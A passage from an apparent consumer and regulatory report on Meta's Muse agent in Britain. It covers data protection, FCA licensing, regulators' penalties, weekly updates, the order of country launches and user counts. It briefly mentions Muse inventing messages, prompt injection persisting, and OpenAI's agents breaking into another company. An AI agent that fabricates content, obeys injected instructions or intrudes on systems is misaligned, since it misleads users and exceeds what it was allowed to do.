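Arnold says companies must build privacy into consumer agents from the start. Much of the detail comes from general data protection law. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) lists the topics in the ICO's January report, including collecting no more data than necessary, accuracy, transparency, security and special category data.

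Muse's notes on other people raise most of these issues. Meta would struggle to show that hourly updates on users' friendships are necessary, and if Muse takes a sarcastic email literally, it may record a quarrel that never happened.

It is even harder for Meta to justify holding special category data, such as health information. If a woman emails her brother about her cancer treatment and his Muse makes a note of it, he can't consent on her behalf, even if he has agreed to let Muse handle health information. Meta needs another legal basis for holding that note, and it isn't obvious which would fit.

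Her complaint would be against Meta rather than her brother, because data protection law doesn't apply to people handling information for purely personal or household reasons. It does apply to people who use Muse for work. Heaton warns businesses that they are responsible for the personal data their agents handle. A self-employed plumber who connects an inbox containing customers' addresses therefore takes on legal duties, unlike a parent who connects school emails.

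The ICO plans to publish guidance on how agents can comply with the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27*. It does not appear to have done so yet, so Meta has to work out for itself how rules written for ordinary databases apply to an agent's memory.

### When Muse would need a financial licence

Finance is different because companies need authorisation before they offer certain services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as banks. Parliament, rather than the FCA, decides which services need authorisation. The requirement depends on what a company does for customers, so one that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation.

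Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists the activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. Applied to requests that someone might give an agent, the general rules would probably work out like this:

| Request | Likely position of the agent's maker |
|---|---|
| "Explain what a stocks and shares ISA is" | General information, normally outside FCA rules |
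| "Which of these two funds should I buy?" | May be giving investment advice |
| "Find me a loan for a sofa and send them my details" | May be acting as a credit broker |
| "Compare car insurance and renew with the cheapest" | May be arranging insurance, especially if it earns a fee |
| "Show all my bank balances in one place" | Probably providing an account information service |
| "Pay the plumber from my bank account" | Probably providing a payment initiation service |

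An agent could also promote a financial product without being asked. If it detected spare money in a user's savings account and suggested a particular fund, the message might be a financial promotion, which an authorised firm generally has to make or approve.

Payments law exempts technical suppliers that support a payment service without ever holding customers' money. But the exemption doesn't cover the services in the last two rows, so Meta couldn't rely on it to link Muse to bank accounts. It is less clear whether the exemption covers buying boots through Link, where Stripe provides the wallet and the substitute card, and Meta's part looks more like passing on an instruction. The FCA has not said publicly how it would classify Muse's own checkout.

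Licensing already seems to have limited the British version of Muse. Faisal reports that, unlike the US version, it initially can't read bank statements or see balances, investments or mortgage details to give personalised money guidance. Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and getting any licences it needed.

This doesn't keep all financial information away from Muse, which may still see some in a connected inbox or in a phone's notifications.

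Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an app that only presents financial information at launch could later gain features that need authorisation, so a company has to keep checking for this. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the FCA as saying that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". Customers can usually take a complaint about an authorised firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but may not be able to if the firm is unauthorised.

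The FCA has asked banks and insurers to consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents, how to recognise them, and what they might owe if an agent makes a mistake. Albu adds that these firms remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplies the AI. A bank that refuses to deal with Muse may therefore be as worried about its own liability as about competition from Meta. The FCA followed up on 30 November with examples of good and poor practice. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that they included a call for clear limits on agents.

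### Powers and maximum penalties

| Regulator | What it can do | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Decide that a company has broken consumer law, order it to change and make it compensate customers | 10% of worldwide annual turnover |
| ICO | Demand information, audit a company, and order it to change or stop its use of personal data | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
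| FCA | Prosecute unauthorised financial business or ask a court to stop it; supervise and fine authorised firms | No fixed limit; individuals can also go to prison for up to two years |
| Ofcom | Demand information and order changes where the Online Safety Act applies | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

The CMA has the newest powers, which since April 2025 have let it decide whether a company has broken consumer law and impose a fine, instead of having to take the company to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) confirms that these powers cover the actions of AI agents in the same way as those of people.

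Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so for the most serious breaches the CMA could fine it up to about $20 billion and the ICO up to about $8 billion. Actual fines have been much smaller. The ICO's £12.7 million penalty against TikTok equals about 45 minutes of Meta's revenue. An order to stop using certain data, or to pay back every affected customer, might worry Meta more than a fine of that size.

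If a firm provides a financial service without authorisation, customers can often get out of agreements they made with or through it and recover their money. Banks and lenders therefore have a reason to avoid working with an agent whose maker lacks the right licence.

### Do early talks protect users?

Regulators can prevent harm by talking to a company before a launch, while a fine only punishes harm afterwards. Meta changed its terms before anyone in Britain had accepted them. Formal cases are slow: TikTok was still contesting its 2023 fine years later. If a case began today, Muse might be a completely different product by the time it ended.

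Meta has volunteered to report to the ICO, but it must still comply with data protection law, and the ICO can open a formal investigation whenever it has grounds, regardless of the talks. Stan reports that the ICO chose xAI as one of 11 developers for a supervision programme that began in 2025, then paused its work with xAI when it opened a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot.

The other ten, including Meta, changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Critics of the voluntary approach could cite the same programme, because after two years of scrutiny the ICO still said that current training practices made it hard for developers to comply with the law.

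In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train AI on British users' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO raised concerns. After talks with the ICO, it went ahead that September with clearer notices and a simpler objection form, but it kept the default that gave it the most data, under which people had to object to keep their posts out. The ICO said it had not given approval. Muse's training setting has the same kind of default, and this history suggests that talks could improve the notices and the objection process without changing it.

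Binding orders don't guarantee good behaviour either. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. But the order at least gave the regulator something specific to enforce. It isn't clear that sending the ICO a late or incomplete report under the voluntary scheme would alone break any rule.

Meta's clearest concession visible to the public is the missing bank connection. It falls under financial regulation, where offering certain services without authorisation is a crime. In data protection, where Meta needs no licence, it launched with training switched on and agreed to report back. This fits the view that talks work best when the regulator can say no before the launch, though this is only one product and Meta may have had other reasons to leave banking out.

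Some people in and outside Parliament want more rules of that kind. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in September whether voluntary commitments from leading AI companies were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company and was not about Muse. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), campaigners asked the Prime Minister for binding duties on AI companies. Sheldon Mills of the FCA suggested in July that Britain should review whether general-purpose models such as ChatGPT need regulating because they influence people's decisions about money, according to Stanciuc's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* (2026).

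The regulators could strengthen the present arrangement without waiting for a new law. The CMA could name the clauses that Meta changed. The ICO could publish a summary of Meta's reports, including the number of serious incidents and what Meta did about each. If the first summary showed that, say, only 2 per cent of British users had ever opened the training setting, the ICO would have good evidence that people don't understand the choice, and a reason to press Meta to change the default.

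Another gap is how the government will treat agents that use public services for citizens. Loosemore argues that it should say, and he knew of no senior figure who had published a position. Mistakes can matter more here than in shopping, because a wrong answer on a benefits form could leave someone with an overpayment to repay. Until the government sets out its rules, it is safer for people to let Muse gather the documents and complete the form themselves.

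The DRCF's members have also set up an online form where people can describe their experience of Muse or other agents. Filling it in is unlikely to get anyone's money back, because the CMA doesn't normally settle individual disputes, so users still need to pursue the shop, their bank or Meta. But the regulators otherwise depend heavily on what Meta chooses to tell them, and they can check that against a user's dated account with screenshots of the permission screen.

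## Weekly updates and expansion to other countries

The regulators' talks with Meta covered Muse as it stood before the UK launch, and Meta is still changing it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, reportedly said in November that Muse would get weekly updates and reach more countries. The latest launch was in the European Union on 7 December. The weekly updates are harder to follow than the launches because Meta does not appear to publish a list of what each one changes.

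### What has changed since September

The American and EU launches were thirteen weeks apart, so a weekly schedule would have meant about a dozen updates between them. Far fewer changes are visible from outside. Most updates probably fix faults or adjust how the model behaves, and a user might notice only that Muse does a familiar job slightly differently.

The table leaves out payments, where Shop Pay has arrived and PayPal has not, and the confidential version, which is also still to come.

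| When | Change or promise | Position in the UK by 7 December |
|---|---|---|
| September | Voice mode | Available; a reviewer in Edinburgh used it two days after the launch |
| By 21 September | Mac app | Missing from the launch list given by Faisal |
| Announced at Connect, Meta's annual conference | Live video conversations with an avatar | No sign of it yet |
| October | New models with better memory and persistence | Meta does not appear to have said that the agent uses them |
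| Date unclear | Phone calls to businesses | Reportedly only for paying users, and only to US businesses |
| Promised since September | Muse on AI glasses | Due "in the months ahead" |

Voice is the clearest improvement to reach Britain. According to the technology site tbreak, the live video feature depends on a model called Muse Realtime Avatar, which also offers customisable voices. It goes further than the avatar that users could create at the American launch, which was a character for the chat.

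Meta often announces a model before saying which products will use it or where. British users should therefore check that a new Muse feature is in the app before planning a task around it, and especially before paying for a subscription to get it.

Dynamic Business' *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget* lists the Mac app among the ways to use Muse in Australia, where Meta launched the agent the week before it did in Britain. British users may well be able to download the app too. They lose little by waiting, since the website works on a Mac and doesn't need permission to read the rest of the screen.

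### AI glasses

In September Meta said Muse would come to its AI glasses "soon". In mid-November it still described this as "coming soon" in Australia, but for the UK and the EU it changed the wording to "in the months ahead". Meta does not appear to have given a date or said which models of its glasses will support Muse.

According to tbreak, the plan is for Muse to turn conversations into actions. If someone tells a friend they have run out of milk, Muse could add it to a shopping list. It could also find a time for the two of them to meet. Both are sensible first tasks because they are easy to undo.

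Buying things through the glasses would be harder, because it is difficult to check an order by ear while walking. Meta could send the approval request to the phone instead, but the glasses would save less time.

Meta's glasses already run Meta AI, which buyers may confuse with Muse. The glasses can't yet do what Muse does, so Muse isn't a reason to buy a pair this Christmas.

### The countries in order

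Canada was the second country to get Muse, ten days after the United States. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) quotes Meta's post on X from that Friday afternoon: "Made it to Canada. Where to next?"

The next country was either Mexico or Japan. AiSeek's *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan in First Expansion* (2026), a news summary, dates the Japanese launch to 23 October and calls it the first outside North America. Mexico is in North America, so it could have come earlier. Ingham wrote on 9 November that Meta had released Muse in Mexico, Singapore and Japan "over the past few weeks", but did not give the dates or the order.

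| Place | Launch | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 September | Meta's own announcement |
| Canada | 18 September | Meta's post on X, quoted by Blake |
| Mexico | By 9 November, perhaps before Japan | Ingham |
| Japan | 23 October | AiSeek |
| Singapore | Probably between 23 October and 9 November | Ingham, with AiSeek on the order |
| Australia | By 18 November | Dynamic Business, citing Meta |
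| United Kingdom | 24 November | Meta's own announcement |
| European Union | 7 December | Meta's own announcement |

The evidence is weakest for Mexico and Singapore because it comes from one sentence in an article about Britain. The Indian press has already published unconfirmed subscription prices, which suggests that India may follow.

Meta seems to follow much the same plan in each country, offering the same agent with local partners. In Australia it had nine partners, including the online retailer Kogan, the stationery chain Officeworks and the ticket seller Ticketek. In Japan it planned to gradually connect Muse to major domestic web services.

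This limits how much British users can learn from reviews written in other countries. An Australian reviewer who buys concert tickets through Ticketek has tested a connection that may have no British equivalent. A test of how well Muse searches a Gmail inbox should be much more relevant to British users, because Gmail is the same service in both countries.

### The EU launch

Meta's EU announcement came 13 days after the British launch. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using Muse to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or find clothes in Milan from the user's saved Reels. Adults can use Muse on iPhone, Android and the web, and Meta also describes talking to it in WhatsApp. GeekRadar notes that the announcement gives no prices for individual countries and, citing The Next Web, that it doesn't name the European partners.

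*Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reported that people in Romania and Germany could already see Muse in their app stores, although Meta had not yet confirmed the launch or the full list of countries. App stores may therefore be a better guide than Meta's newsroom to where Muse has just become available.

Meta does not appear to have explained why the EU had to wait until December. Regulation is the most obvious explanation, though it is unconfirmed publicly. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told the Commission about the coming launch. Schock (2026) notes in *Meta Muse* that the Commission did not approve the launch. The Commission also has not designated Muse under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that puts extra duties on the largest platforms.

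Relations between Meta and the Commission were improving in at least one other case. On the same day, the Commission said it was ready to accept commitments Meta had offered in an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*). The timing may be a coincidence. A simpler explanation for the delay is that Meta wanted to sign up partners and translate the product first.

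### Ten million, eleven million and the difference

Meta's user figures look inconsistent because they count different things:

- CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), published on 22 October, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half.
- AiSeek attributes the same figure to Mark Zuckerberg, and separately cites a Japanese report of more than 10 million downloads within a month of the North American launch. Another count put the American downloads alone at 10 million after about 40 days.
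- Ingham reported on 9 November that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada.

A download means someone installed the app, and a setup means they finished creating an account. A daily user is someone who used Muse on a given day. These three counts can differ widely.

| Person | Downloads | Setups | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs Muse on a phone and a tablet, and uses it every day | 2 | 1 | 1 |
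| Uses it every evening, but only in WhatsApp | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs it and gives up halfway through signing up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signs up in September and never returns | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

Even these totals depend on who is counting, since some firms count a second device as another download and others don't.

The figures of 10 million setups and 10 million downloads can both be right, and they are similar partly by chance. Ingham doesn't define the 11 million "users", but the figure most likely counts setups, because it covers the same two countries as Zuckerberg's and is slightly higher. It excludes Mexico, Japan and Singapore, where Muse was already available by then.

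These figures don't give a reliable growth rate. Ten million setups in 44 days is about 227,000 a day, while one million more in the next 18 days would be about 56,000 a day, a steep fall. But both totals are rounded, and Meta may have counted the 11 million well before the article appeared. If it did so only a week after the first figure, the rate was about 143,000 a day.

Total setups can also overstate interest, since the number doesn't fall when people stop using the agent. The number of daily users is more informative, and outside estimates of it for the US more than doubled between October and the end of November. Signups could have slowed during those weeks while existing account holders used the agent more.

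Meta has said that online shopping is the most popular use, cited by a quarter of its North American users. That helps explain why Meta is hurrying to sign up shops in each new country, especially as it plans to take a fee on purchases. The figure may include people who only compare products, so it doesn't show that a quarter of users have completed a purchase.

Zuckerberg called Muse "one of our most successful launches ever" and expects it to "serve billions of people". Two billion would be about 180 times the 11 million. Meta could plausibly reach that many people because they already use WhatsApp, but it would still have to persuade them to let Muse run their errands.

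Zuckerberg also talks of giving everyone "personal superintelligence". Wang's essay on superintelligence, or AI far more intelligent than people, is warier. *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the essay's argument that such systems could advance research faster than humans can understand or monitor, and that the industry should build technology that leaves people in charge. *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported on the essay on 23 November, the day before the UK launch.

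### What weekly changes mean for a user

A user can't keep an old version of Muse by refusing to update the app, because the agent runs in Meta's cloud. Meta can presumably change the model, its instructions or Sentinel's rules there without the user installing anything. Muse might then handle the same request differently from one day to the next, even if the app looks the same.

Fast updates help security. Meta fixed the flaw in the Mac app within a day of its disclosure, and a company that updated its software twice a year would have left people exposed for longer.

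When Muse gains new features, unwelcome surprises are most likely to come from permissions users have already given. Suppose a user lets Muse reply to a plumber's messages when it can only reply in writing. If Meta later lets Muse phone British businesses, it would be unclear whether that permission covers calling the plumber. Meta might ask the user again, which would be the right design, but the user can avoid the ambiguity by giving permission for one job or a fixed period.

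Recurring jobs need a similar check. If a daily search for a second-hand pram has worked well for a month, the user has probably stopped reading the results closely. After an update, Muse could start including prams too far away to collect, or stop searching one of the websites.

A few minutes once a month, or after any visible change, should catch most of this:

- Look through the connected accounts, standing permissions and training setting. An update may have added an option that didn't exist when the user last looked.
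- Repeat one small job with a known answer, such as the search for a school's October emails, and see whether Muse still finds the same number.
- Open the list of recurring jobs and stop any that no longer matter.
- Check the plan and the allowance. tbreak reports that Muse asks for a payment card even though it is free to start, because usage can move onto a paid plan. This may vary by country, but anyone who has given card details should find out whether reaching the limit stops Muse or starts a charge.

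The known-answer test is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on Meta announcing anything. But Muse could pass the email test and still be worse at filling a basket, so the test should resemble the job that matters most to the user.

### What they mean for anyone judging Muse

Any review of Muse needs a date, a country and a note of whether the reviewer used the app, the website or WhatsApp. Meta has had three months to fix whatever stopped the pizza order in September, and a train booking that worked in November may not work in January.

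Weekly updates also make it hard for outsiders to measure improvement. Suppose a tester gives Muse 20 errands and it completes 14, then completes 17 out of 20 after an update. The success rate has risen from 70 to 85 per cent, but with so few errands, a gap that large could easily arise by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size, the tester would need about 120 errands on each version. Few reviewers could finish that many real purchases and bookings in a week, and by then Meta might have changed Muse again.

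Testers can partly solve the problem by repeating the same errands on a fixed day each month and recording the approval screens as well as the results. This would measure Muse over a season instead of a single version. They would still have to allow for shops redesigning their websites, which can make Muse look worse when it hasn't changed.

A single update could fix some of the problems reported here, such as invented messages or a stuck checkout. Amazon's block will last until Amazon lifts it or a court intervenes, and an ordinary update is unlikely to end prompt injection.

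Meta could make the updates much easier to follow by publishing a dated list of changes for each country, starting with those that affect permissions or approval requests. Software companies have long published such lists for programmers, and a parent who lets Muse read emails from their child's school has at least as much reason to want one.
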